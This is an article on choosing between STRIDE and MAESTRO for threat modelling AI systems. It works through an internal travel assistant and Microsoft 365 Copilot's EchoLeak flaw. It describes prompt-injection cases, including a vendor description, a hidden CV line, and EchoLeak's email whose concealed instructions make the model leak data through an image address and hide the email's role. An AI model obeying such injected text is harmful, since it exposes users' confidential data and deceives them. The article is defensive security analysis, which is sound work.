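# When to use STRIDE, MAESTRO or a blended approach to threat modelling an AI system

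## What STRIDE and MAESTRO each ask about a system

Threat modelling means examining a system's design to find how its security could fail, and deciding what to do about it. The best-known method is STRIDE, a list of six categories of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999 with operating systems, servers and office programs in mind. MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is meant for AI systems that act on their own. Its users divide the system into seven layers and work through a list of threats for each.

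A team threat modelling an AI system can use STRIDE, which its security staff probably already know, learn MAESTRO, or combine the two in a blended approach. The choice matters because time for this work is short, and the method largely determines what the team spends it on. Each approach produces a threat model, which is a structured account of what the system is, what can go wrong with it, what its makers will do about that, and whether the work was good enough.

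### Four questions and a diagram

Those four parts correspond to four questions that Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling in Microsoft's development process for some years, developed between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) asks people not to reword them. "What are we working on?" keeps a team focused on the part it is changing now, whereas "What are we building?" would lead it to revisit everything it finished long ago. "What can go wrong?" avoids arguments about what counts as a threat. "What are we going to do about it?" leaves room for answers other than a repair, since a team may also drop the feature, accept the risk or transfer it. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the work found the problems and whether it was worth the time. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by a group of practitioners in 2020,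 softened the last question to a "good enough" job. Shostack thinks the softer version helps beginners but distracts from improvement over the years.

Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. An outside party is anyone or anything beyond the team's control, such as a user or another company's website. A process is running code, a data store is a file or database, and a flow is data moving between any of these. The team also draws trust boundaries, which are lines where data or requests pass between parties or parts of the system that it trusts to different degrees. Shostack's 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* gives two reasons why the company settled on this kind of diagram: it is easy to understand, and a great many attacks travel with data.

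Drawing a diagram of the system can reveal problems before anyone has named a threat. *Threat Modeling*, written in 2006 by four Microsoft employees (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues), uses the example of an invented company that collects accounting files from its sales force and analyses them on a server. The first diagram included a database that nobody read. The customer had not mentioned the readers, who had nothing to do with the problem at hand, but data could leak to them, so the second diagram included them. It also showed the salespeople's computers only as outside parties, because an attacker who controls a laptop can make it send anything.

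### Six categories of effect

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) appeared in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999, and the public could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. It defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, so an accident can be a threat. Each category in its STRIDE list is the loss of one property that a secure system should have. The examples below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), which Shostack published for Microsoft's developers.

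| Category | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication (parties are who they claim to be) | A site passes itself off as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity (only the right people change data or code, and only in the right ways) | Someone alters a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can plausibly deny what they did) | A user denies having sent an email |
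| Information disclosure | Confidentiality (only the intended people see data) | A list of customers appears on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability (the system is ready when people need it) | An attacker crashes a web server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation (people do only what they have permission to do) | A remote internet user runs commands on the machine |

STRIDE's first category widened between the two documents. In 1999 it was "spoofing of user identity", but by 2007 it covered impersonating anything, and Shostack's examples include a Windows system file. The wider definition is more useful for AI systems because a program can also pretend to be a tool or another agent.

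At first, Microsoft's teams did not know how to apply the six STRIDE categories. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* (2007) describes large meetings in which people pointed at each part of the diagram and asked what the spoofing threat against it might be, then the tampering threat, and so on. The solution, called STRIDE-per-element, was to consider only the categories that make sense for each type of element. A data store does not run at a privilege level of its own, so elevation of privilege cannot apply to it. A person can lie about who she is or what she did, but tampering with her is not a meaningful threat to software.

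| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | yes | | yes | | | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data store | | yes | if it holds logs | yes | yes | |
| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |

Hernan and colleagues gave data stores only three categories. The 2007 post added repudiation for logs because they are the usual defence against a user who denies an action, and an attacker who wants to deny one may therefore flood the log first.

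The table also determines how many questions there are to answer. A diagram with *E* outside parties, *P* processes, *D* data stores (of which *L* hold logs) and *F* data flows has 2*E* + 6*P* + 3*D* + *L* + 3*F*. A minimal lookup service, with one user, one process, one database and a request and a reply on each side of the process, has 2 + 6 + 3 + 12 = 23. Shostack says a typical Microsoft diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, which at three questions per element means 30 to 450 questions. Some questions deserve more time than others. Hernan and colleagues spend more time on a flow that crosses the internet than on one that stays inside a trust boundary, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes the usual practice as going from boundary to boundary.

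STRIDE's six words don't identify specific attacks. Hernan and colleagues had discussed tampering with sales data on its way to the server, but had missed that a salesperson could send the same valid file twice, for instance to win a trip to Hawaii. They noticed this only when they turned to a list of ready-made questions in a Microsoft handbook, which included one about replayed messages. So STRIDE's own teachers already used it with a catalogue of known attacks. They also admitted that they could not prove a system safe by showing that its parts were safe, because threats often appear only when people join systems together.

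Sources disagree somewhat about how far a novice can get with the STRIDE categories alone. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* recommends STRIDE to beginners but warns that it may miss design flaws that only a person thinking like an attacker will catch. Shostack compares the instruction to "think like an attacker" to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. In 2008 he found that the phrase meant nothing to many of Microsoft's engineers, who were reluctant to admit it.

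### Models that follow instructions in the data

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. A tool is a function or outside service that the model can call, such as a database query or a booking interface. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools. Slides from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, list such systems in order of increasing independence: chatbots, company chatbots with retrieval, single agents that plan several steps, and systems of many agents.

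All of them are open to prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, message or tool response. SQL injection is an older, similar attack in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that a complete fix is unlikely because the attack exploits how the model is meant to work.

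Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper on STRIDE doesn't use the phrase "prompt injection", but some of its wording comes close. It lists "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly" as a common feature of tampering, and under elevation of privilege it mentions untrusted data that runs as code inside a trusted process. An engineer who knows about prompt injection can easily classify it under STRIDE, but one who has never heard of it wouldn't learn from STRIDE's six category names that a sentence in an email could be an attack.

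### Seven layers and fifty threats

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), a long post on the Alliance's blog, contains many such hints. MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. The post centres on a seven-layer reference architecture, also by Huang, and gives each layer a short description and a "threat landscape" of six or more items.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Two of the listed threats | Number listed |
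|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation models | The language model or other core model | Inputs crafted to make the model err; a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour | 6 |
| L2 Data operations | Databases, document stores, retrieval | Poisoned training data; malicious data in the retrieval process | 6 |
| L3 Agent frameworks | The software kits from which developers build agents | Harmful user input that the framework fails to check; malicious code in a dependency | 6 |
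| L4 Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers, cloud services | Malicious code in a container image; an intruder's movement from one part of the infrastructure to others | 6 |
| L5 Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs, monitoring | False data in the monitoring system; secrets that leak through logs | 6 |
| L6 Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all other layers | Evasion of AI security agents; security agents whose decisions nobody can explain | 7 |
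| L7 Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and one another | Manipulation of an agent into misusing its tools; an impostor agent | 13 |

That makes fifty entries, or forty-four distinct ones, because denial of service appears four times (under L2, L3, L4 and L5), model theft three times and training data poisoning twice. The repetition is useful because databases and monitoring systems often need different people to keep them running, and separate entries make clear what each group is responsible for.

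Huang describes L6 as covering the security and compliance controls of the whole system, but all seven of its threats concern AI agents that do security work, such as one that watches for intruders. A company without such agents will find almost nothing in L6 to answer. L6 also has no plain question about who may do what. The nearest entry is under L7, where Huang lists attacks on the identity and authorisation of agents.

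Prompt injection is missing from all seven lists. Huang names it once, in a later set of eight architecture patterns, as the threat to a conversational agent with few constraints on its input, and recommends input validation and safety filters. Several listed threats are similar, including malicious data in retrieval (L2), input validation attacks (L3) and manipulation of an agent's goals or tools (L7), so a reader who already knows about prompt injection could file it under one of those. But a team that uses only the lists can finish without seeing the term. A later volunteer playbook for the method, agentic-threat-modeling, adds it to the layers, assigning direct prompt injection to L1 and the indirect form to L3.

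After the layers come threats that cross them. A cross-layer threat starts in one MAESTRO layer and does its harm in another. Huang's example begins with a weakness in the container infrastructure (L4), through which an attacker reaches a running agent; from there he puts malicious data into the agent's data store (L2), and the next update of the model learns from it (L1). The post lists five such threats:

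- supply chain attacks, where a compromised component in one layer affects others;
- lateral movement, where an intruder uses access to one layer to reach the next;
- privilege escalation, where an agent or attacker gains rights in one layer and uses them in another;
- data leakage, where sensitive data from one layer becomes visible through another;
- goal misalignment cascades, where one agent's wrong goal spreads to the agents it deals with.

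These five headings address the difficulty that Hernan and colleagues acknowledged in 2006. They are short, though, and Huang shows how to search for these threats only in the container example.

The procedure has six steps. A team (1) divides its system according to the seven layers and notes what its agents can do, what they are for and how they interact; (2) adapts each layer's list to the system; (3) looks for threats that cross layers; (4) rates every threat by likelihood and impact; (5) plans controls; and (6) puts them in place, watches for new threats and updates the model. Step 1 answers Shostack's first question, steps 2 and 3 the second, and steps 4 and 5 most of the third. Only the monitoring in step 6 relates to the fourth, and it shows whether the system is behaving, not whether the analysis was good. The article in Infosecurity Magazine places MAESTRO under the first question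 alone and uses other catalogues for the second, which understates how much MAESTRO's fifty threats help to answer the second question.

The method has since spread beyond Huang's post. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies its own taxonomy of agent threats to real systems. The playbook builds on both texts and expands the six steps to ten phases, adding stages for business context, kinds of attacker and trust boundaries. Trust boundaries come from the older tradition and are not mentioned in Huang's six steps. Although Huang put "multi-agent" in the name, the playbook's contributors say in agentic-threat-modeling's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* that all seven layers also apply to a single agent.

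### What each method leaves to the team

STRIDE classifies the effects of attacks, but the team has to draw its own diagram of the system and bring its own knowledge of attacks. MAESTRO divides the system into parts and provides a checklist of attacks, but the team still has to work out which attacks matter and what they would do.

Suppose an outsider changes a refund policy in the document store from which a customer service assistant retrieves its answers. A team using STRIDE will consider tampering with the store and record the threat only if the store is in its diagram. A team using MAESTRO does not depend on the diagram in the same way, because L2 includes a retrieval process and lists malicious data among the threats to it. In the cross-layer step, the team then considers what the assistant will do with the false policy. However, MAESTRO's seven layers will not prompt the team to consider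 an attack that is missing from their lists, whereas STRIDE's "tampering" category is broad enough to include attacks that no one has invented yet.

STRIDE and MAESTRO overlap considerably. Impersonation, tampering, repudiation and denial of service all appear among Huang's fifty threats, some under the same names. The playbook calls the methods complementary and matches each STRIDE category with the layers where it mainly occurs. For example, it matches spoofing with L7 and L6, tampering with L2 and L3, and repudiation with L5. It matches no category with L1, the model itself, although Huang lists model theft there, and model theft is information disclosure. Huang also puts repudiation under L7 rather than L5, so assigning a threat to a layer takes judgement, as assigning it to a STRIDE category does.

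Huang says STRIDE is easy to learn and a good starting point for AI agents. However, he argues that it lacks the scope for data poisoning and adversarial machine learning (attacks on what a model learns or how it processes its input), handles autonomous behaviour poorly, and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. He concludes that it needs "significant augmentation", meaning new categories or adapted old ones, and later practitioners have tried both.

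STRIDE's tampering category covers an attacker who alters a company's training data, because the 1999 definition includes any unauthorised change to stored information. This weakens the objection about data poisoning, although STRIDE has no specific prompt to look for it. The category fits less well when an attacker publishes a misleading web page that the company later collects, because no one has made an unauthorised change.

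Interaction between agents is harder to analyse with STRIDE. One of Huang's examples is collusion, such as several AI systems manipulating market prices together. Two pricing agents that settle on a high price may each have proved their identity, changed only the prices they had permission to change and left a complete record, so customers pay too much even though all six properties hold. Goals that are wrong from the start raise the same difficulty. If an attacker rewrites a trading agent's goal, that is tampering, but if its owner worded the goal badly, the agent is fully authorised to make the trades that lose money. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covers such accidents, but none of their six categories describes them.

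Because an agent acts autonomously, the claim in the 2007 Microsoft post that the same diagram always has the same threats is only partly true of it. A diagram can show every tool the designers let the agent reach, but the model chooses during each run which to call and in what order. With five tools and runs of one to four calls, there are 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 possible sequences for a single diagram. Some of them may be attack paths, sequences of steps by which an input leads to harm across several components. Examining the elements one by one will not reveal which sequences are attack paths, and neither will Huang's layers, though his third step does call for looking for them.

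A reader can accept all of Huang's criticisms of STRIDE and still use the four questions, because STRIDE is only one way to answer the second of them. Shostack holds that the questions are not specific to any technology and work for crossing a busy street as well as for software. He claims less for STRIDE. In 2008 he did not claim that the per-element table applied universally. He explained that it reflected the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. In 2024 he wrote that people should be able to do threat modelling without knowing STRIDE at all.

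The two camps disagree about how long a list of AI threats should be. Adrienne Dandy of Shostack's consultancy agrees that nobody can model a language model as if it were a traditional database, because its boundaries are fuzzier and its behaviour varies. But in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, she objects to long catalogues of AI threats. She says that in her firm's work with clients, they take too much training, repeat what ordinary security engineering already covers and produce findings no one can act on. She does not mention MAESTRO, but the complaint about repetition fits its list, which has four entries for denial of service. Her firm's alternative, PHANTOM-B, is a supplement to STRIDE that is short enough to fit on a wallet card.

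Neither side gives measurements to support its case. Huang's post contains no trial of MAESTRO on a system, and he runs a company that sells AI consulting and training. Dandy reports her clients' frustration without figures, in a post that also invites readers to order Shostack's new book. The older claim for STRIDE is not much better supported. Hernan and colleagues wrote that in nearly every case Microsoft's teams found a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later, but they gave no numbers.

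## An internal travel assistant that only looks up records

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, uses one invented system to show when each method is worth using. A company wants an AI system that books cheap flights for its staff. In the first version, an employee types a question, and an AI process answers it from a single internal store of approved vendors and employées' travel profiles. The process calls no outside service and makes no decisions. Bishop Fox recommends STRIDE alone for this version.

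The article is not entirely clear about whether the assistant only looks up records, since it also mentions that the process "retrieves or submits data". The analysis below assumes that it only reads, which is the easiest case for STRIDE.

### The diagram and its 23 checks

The data flow diagram has one outside party (the employee), one process (the assistant), one data store and four flows. The employee sends a question to the assistant, the assistant sends a query to the store, the store returns the records, and the assistant sends an answer to the employee. A trust boundary separates the employee from the assistant because the employee can type anything.

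This is the minimal lookup service described earlier, so STRIDE-per-element gives 23 checks, most of them quick. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats in a tiny diagram and adds that many or most of them don't matter in practice. Here, many also share a control, so the 23 checks reduce to eight threats. Bishop Fox names threats in all six categories but no controls for this version. The controls in the table are ordinary practice for an internal database.

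| Threat | Checks it covers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a colleague's login to ask about her trips | Spoofing of the employee (1) | Company-wide login; the assistant takes the person's identity from the login, never from the question |
| Another program poses as the assistant and queries the store | Spoofing of the assistant (1) | A separate account for the assistant, with credentials that expire |
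| Someone alters the vendor list, a profile or the assistant's instructions | Tampering with the store and the assistant (2) | Read-only access for the assistant; named editors; review of changes |
| An employee denies a lookup, or nobody can tell what the assistant read | Repudiation by the employee and the assistant (2) | A log of who asked, which records the assistant read and what it answered |
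| The assistant shows one employee another's profile | Information disclosure from the assistant and the store (2) | The database returns only records that the person asking may see |
| An employee gets the assistant to do something outside her role | Elevation of privilege in the assistant (1) | An account with no rights beyond the lookups it needs |
| Someone on the network reads or changes a message | Tampering and disclosure on four flows (8) | Encrypted connections on which both ends prove their identity |
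| Long or repeated questions overload the system | Denial of service against the assistant, the store and four flows (6) | A limit on questions per person and on the time a query may take |

The diagram leaves out the person who maintains the vendor list and the profiles. It shows data being read from the store but never written to it, and Hernan and colleagues warn against such "magic" data sources because data has to come from somewhere. Adding that person, the program she edits with and the two flows between her and the store brings 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 more checks, for a total of 37.

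The diagram also omits the language model, which Bishop Fox draws as a separate element only in the next version of the system. If the company rents the model from a supplier, every request sends an employee's question and profile outside the company. The supplier is then another outside party with a data flow in each direction, which adds eight checks. A team can find both omissions with ordinary STRIDE practice if it checks the diagram for gaps before working through the categories.

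### Replacing the assistant with a search form

Bishop Fox uses STRIDE alone for this assistant because an ordinary process in its place would face materially the same threats. It argues against STRIDE for more advanced agents because they play several roles at once. Such an agent is a process, but it can also behave like a data store, a data flow or a person with intentions. The lookup assistant has only one role, so STRIDE's categories fit it.

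A team can turn this reasoning into a test:

1. Write the threat table for the assistant.
2. Replace the assistant with a search form that does the same job. The employee picks a vendor or a profile from a menu, and the form shows the record. The login, accounts and connections stay as they were.
3. Go through the table again. Note every threat that exists only with the assistant, every threat that becomes much easier to carry out, and every control that works for the form but not for the assistant.
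4. If there is nothing to note, use STRIDE alone. Otherwise, examine whatever caused the difference with the help of a catalogue of AI threats.

In Bishop Fox's example, most rows stay the same because logins, logs and encrypted connections work the same way for both programs. Overload is a borderline case. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three threat modelling methods on a system with a language model. All three identified the processes that relied on the model as targets for denial of service, mainly because model operations need a lot of computing and outsiders control the input. A search form needs very little computing. But a limit on questions per person protects both programs, and an attacker needs a company login to reach either. The access an attacker needs can change a threat's score considerably. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a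 review that applies STRIDE to language models, scores an attack that wastes the model's capacity higher in a scenario where the attacker needs no privileges than in one where the attacker needs high privileges. For an internal assistant, the main difference from the form is the amount of computing it uses, which hardly justifies a second method.

The test works only if the people applying it know how a language model differs from a form, a weakness that Bishop Fox does not discuss. A team that has never heard of prompt injection will compare the two programs, see no difference and conclude that STRIDE is enough.

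A short list of differences would help, and the MAESTRO playbook, Agentic Threat Modeling, nearly provides one. It matches its threats to a public catalogue of software weaknesses and describes five as AI-specific, with no counterpart in the catalogue: invented answers that spread, overloaded human reviewers, users' misplaced trust in the system, inconsistent answers to the same question, and collusion between agents. The lookup assistant has no reviewers and no fellow agents, so only invented answers, misplaced trust and inconsistent answers apply to it.

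Prompt injection also belongs on the list. It is not among the five because the playbook treats it as analogous to traditional injection flaws, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) disagrees. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that developers should instead see a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own rights for the attacker's benefit. For the substitution test, the NCSC is right, because a search form can display a hostile instruction without obeying it.

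### Where the assistant and the form part ways

Suppose each vendor's entry includes a description that the vendor wrote. The form displays the description, but the assistant's model reads it together with the employee's question, so a travel agency could add a sentence telling any AI system to recommend that agency first. None of the eight controls stops this, because the agency had permission to write its description, the connections are encrypted, and the log shows a normal lookup. The Record reports a similar example from the NCSC, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the system to approve the applicant for interview.

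Notes that employees write in their own profiles carry the same risk whenever the assistant retrieves them to answer a colleague's question. Mail from outsiders is more exposed to attack because anyone can send it.

Security specialists don't agree on where such an attack belongs in STRIDE. The security company Sophos lists prompt injection under spoofing and tampering in its table, but under spoofing and information disclosure in its text. Any of these categories will do once the team has thought of the attack, and Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to dwell on terminology.

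The surest control is to keep free text away from the model. The company can replace descriptions with menu choices, or have ordinary code display the descriptions beside the answer without passing them to the model. Either change makes the assistant resemble the form again. Filters are weaker. The NCSC mentions detecting injections, training models to prioritise real instructions and marking which text is data, but it regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing the risk and impact, and reconsidering the use of a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

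The assistant can also differ from the form in its access rights. An assistant often has one account that can read every profile, while each employee may see only her own. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* treats this as a trust boundary problem, because the agent's account can cross a boundary that the person asking is not allowed to cross. A form could use the same account, but its programmer would have written the query to fetch only the logged-in employee's record, so she could see someone else's only through a programming error. If the model composes the query, a persuasively worded request may be enough to get another employee's record.

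Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, from December 2025, shows how this can happen. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making AI agents without programming. They gave it access to invented customer records stored in Microsoft's SharePoint. A simple prompt injection made the agent disclose several customers' records, including credit card information, against its instructions. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* names overly broad permissions as one of the causes. Tenable's agent could also change bookings, which the lookup assistant cannot, but the leak required only read access.

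STRIDE does point to this problem. Under elevation of privilege, Bishop Fox itself mentions an AI process with broader access to the store than it needs. But the control has to change because, unlike the form's fixed query, an instruction such as "show employees only their own profile" depends on the model, which may fail to follow it. The database has to enforce the rule, preferably by running each query with the rights of the employee who asked. A manipulated assistant can then show that employee only what she could have looked up herself.

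Teams may still overlook the issue. All three methods in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, one of them inspired by STRIDE, were strongest on threats such as prompt injection and poisoned data. The study found limited or no coverage of excessive agency, OWASP's term for a model with more access or freedom than its task requires.

Even with clean data and narrow rights, the assistant can make mistakes that the form can't, because the form shows either a record or nothing. The model may name a vendor that isn't on the list, or attach one vendor's conditions to another. If the employee checks the list before she books, little harm follows. If she doesn't, or if somebody connects the assistant's answers to the booking software, the order goes to the invented vendor. Like a trading agent's badly worded goal, this mistake fits none of the STRIDE categories. The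 remedy is to show the record next to the answer, and to have other software read the store directly rather than the assistant's answers.

### What MAESTRO would add, and what it would cost

None of the playbook's examples is a lookup assistant, but Agentic Threat Modeling's *Worked Example* describes a similar system, a customer support agent that answers questions from a company's documents. The example lists eighteen threats, fifteen within the layers and three across them. Six depend on things the travel assistant lacks, such as outside customers, a queue of answers awaiting human review, and tools that create or change customer records. Another seven match rows in the STRIDE table, including stolen credentials, floods of queries and poor logs.

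That leaves five threats. Three are prompt injections: one in a single question, one spread over a conversation, and one hidden in a document. The fourth is an invented answer. The fifth is a legal problem that a STRIDE analysis would be unlikely to find. When someone exercises her right to have her data deleted, the company removes it from the main database, but a copy may survive in the index that the assistant searches, which wouldn't happen if the assistant queried the database directly.

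So a MAESTRO pass would mostly add differences that a team must already know to apply the substitution test. The playbook is more useful for this purpose than Huang's original lists, which do not name prompt injection. It would not replace the test, because the team would still have to check whether its own vendor descriptions are free text.

The time the analysis takes depends heavily on whether the company classifies travel profiles, which are personal data, as confidential. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Quick Reference* estimates two to four hours for a lightweight analysis, one to two days for a standard one and two to five days for a full one. The criteria in its decision tree are whether the system is critical to the business or to safety, handles confidential data, faces the public, acts without human oversight or includes several agents. For an internal assistant whose users read its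 answers, confidential data could be the only criterion that applies. If it does apply, the tree leads straight to the full analysis, and the company would spend up to five days on a system for which Bishop Fox would not use MAESTRO at all.

Neither source supports its position with measurements. The full analysis seems excessive, though, because STRIDE handles this system's confidentiality well. At five minutes each, the 23 checks take just under two hours.

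A quicker option is Agentic Threat Modeling's *Quickstart*, which is meant to produce ten to fifteen threats in half an hour. It allows ten minutes for a checklist of 27 entries, or about 22 seconds each. That is enough time to notice that invented answers or stale records are relevant, but not to work out what to do about them. The Quickstart makes sense as a supplement to a finished STRIDE table, because the team has already dealt with most of the entries by then.

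### The playbook's lower limit

According to the *Overview* of the Agentic Threat Modeling playbook, MAESTRO is probably overkill for a simple, stateless call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy. A stateless call carries nothing over from earlier requests. For anything beyond such a call, the playbook claims that MAESTRO's layers will reveal threats that traditional methods miss.

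Whether the travel assistant qualifies depends on whether the model or ordinary code fetches the records. If the model decides what to query, the database is a tool and the assistant is over the limit. If ordinary code finds the employee's record and passes it to the model to phrase the answer, the model has no tool, and the assistant can stay under the limit as long as it keeps no memory of earlier conversations. The two designs may look the same to the user, but the second is easier to analyse. It is also safer, because a prompt cannot make the model fetch another employee's profile.

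A system under the playbook's limit can still differ from the form. A program that sends one CV at a time to a model and asks for a verdict may have no tools or memory, yet a sentence the applicant hid in the CV can still change the verdict. The playbook's limit concerns what the model can do, whereas the substitution test also covers what the model reads and what people do with its answers. A team that wants to rely on STRIDE alone should therefore apply the test even to a system the playbook exempts.

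It should also repeat the test when the records change. Microsoft considers the threats to a component permanent only while its diagram is accurate and its design stays the same, and the playbook calls for a new analysis when a team adds components or integrations. A new "notes" field in the travel profile adds no component or integration, and the diagram still shows one store and 23 checks. But the model now reads whatever employees write in that field, so whoever approves new fields needs to know that this one requires repeating the test.

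## An office assistant that reads mail from outsiders

Employees known to the company write the notes in a travel profile, but an assistant that reads mail also takes in text from anyone who has an employee's address. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, answers an employee's question by searching her mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history and adding the relevant passages to the model's input. In early 2025 it only answered questions, like the lookup assistant, and could not send an email on its own, but researchers found a way to make it leak confidential data to a stranger.

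### How one email could leak a company's data

The researchers worked at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' own account. In outline, the attack had four steps:

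1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions that seem to be meant for her. It touches on many common office topics, so that Copilot will retrieve it for many different questions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot something. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents and passes everything to the model.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
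4. The employee's browser tries to display the image and requests that address, which delivers the information to the outsider's server.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention its existence, so the answer did not show that an outsider was involved. Anything in the model's input could leak, including the chat history and every document Copilot had retrieved.

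Microsoft had safeguards against this, and each failed. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections but missed instructions that never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers but did not recognise every way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from anywhere on request.

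Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which draws on public sources. Customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks.

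Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a public record of the flaw, shows that the two agreed on how easy the attack was. Microsoft, unlike the database, counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the harm reached beyond the flawed component.

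### Four components that pass their review

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Christian Schneider (2026), a security architect who reviews AI systems for clients, uses EchoLeak to show how a STRIDE review can go wrong. He imagines a team that examines an office assistant one component at a time. He is not describing a review that Microsoft carried out.

| Component | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| Mail intake | Access to the mailbox requires a login and is limited; standard controls partly confirm who sent each email |
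| Retrieval | Software parses and filters the input, and nothing trusts retrieved content directly |
| Model | Only authorised people can reach the model and its standing instructions; it grants users no rights |
| Tool connectors | The assistant can use only listed tools, each with a permission check |

Schneider gives three reasons why the whole system can still fail. First, an attacker's text keeps its meaning after it enters the system and can influence the model's reasoning later. Second, the harm results from a chain of causes across several components, but the team assesses each component separately. Third, the attacker misuses legitimate functions, so no step involves a forged identity, a broken login or altered code.

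The second reason fits EchoLeak best. The email's danger depends on which documents Copilot retrieves alongside it, and the answer's danger depends on what the browser does with an image address. Someone who reviews only the mail intake or only the model cannot judge either danger.

The first reason fits this case less well. The email waited in the mailbox until the employee asked a suitable question, and nothing in the STRIDE categories would lead a team to consider that delay. But Ravia reports that the attack worked within a single question and answer, so nothing had to build up over several turns. Lasting influence is a bigger problem for assistants that store their own memories and reuse them in later conversations.

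Schneider overstates the third reason. In *Every Component Passed Review*, the slides for a talk, he says that what went wrong "wasn't a bug" and that there was no injection vulnerability. Microsoft's entry in the GCVE record describes the flaw as "AI command injection" and assigns it to the standard class of injection weaknesses. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack and calls the bypass of the browser's list of approved addresses traditional. The model worked as designed when it followed instructions in its input, but the safeguards around it did not.

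Some of the four passes are also too generous. The retrieval component passes on the grounds that nothing trusts retrieved content directly, but the model did. A reviewer who asked what the model would do with an instruction in a retrieved email would have failed the component. The list of components also omits the browser, through which the data left. Including it in the diagram would have given a team reason to ask what an answer could make the browser load.

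### STRIDE along the whole path

Schneider himself says an attack like EchoLeak looks acceptable to a team that applies STRIDE to each component, but not to one that applies it to the attack path. His slides reserve STRIDE for individual components. The claim about paths is easy to check because Copilot always retrieved, answered and displayed in that order. The path has four flows.

| Flow | What it carries | STRIDE category |
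|---|---|---|
| Outsider to mailbox | An email with instructions in it | None necessarily; the attack works from any sender's address |
| Mailbox to model | The email, next to internal documents | Tampering: a stranger's text changes what the model does |
| Model to browser | An answer with internal data in an image address | Tampering: the employee did not ask for the image |
| Browser to outside server | A request that contains the data | Information disclosure |

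Other researchers have also fitted this kind of attack into STRIDE's original categories. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs AI agents on users' own computers, applies STRIDE at the boundaries that data crosses. It classifies untrusted text that reaches the model's prompt as tampering. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak privilege escalation, because an outsider gets Copilot to fetch data that the outsider could not reach directly. Microsoft's advisory has "information disclosure" in its title. So the six categories cover EchoLeak, and the failure in Schneider's example comes from reviewing the parts one at a time.

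A team that follows the flows can still miss this threat. The usual check for information disclosure on a flow is whether somebody on the network could read it, and the usual control is encryption. The browser's request could pass that check because it is addressed to the attacker, who doesn't have to intercept it. The team has to ask what each flow carries and who receives it.

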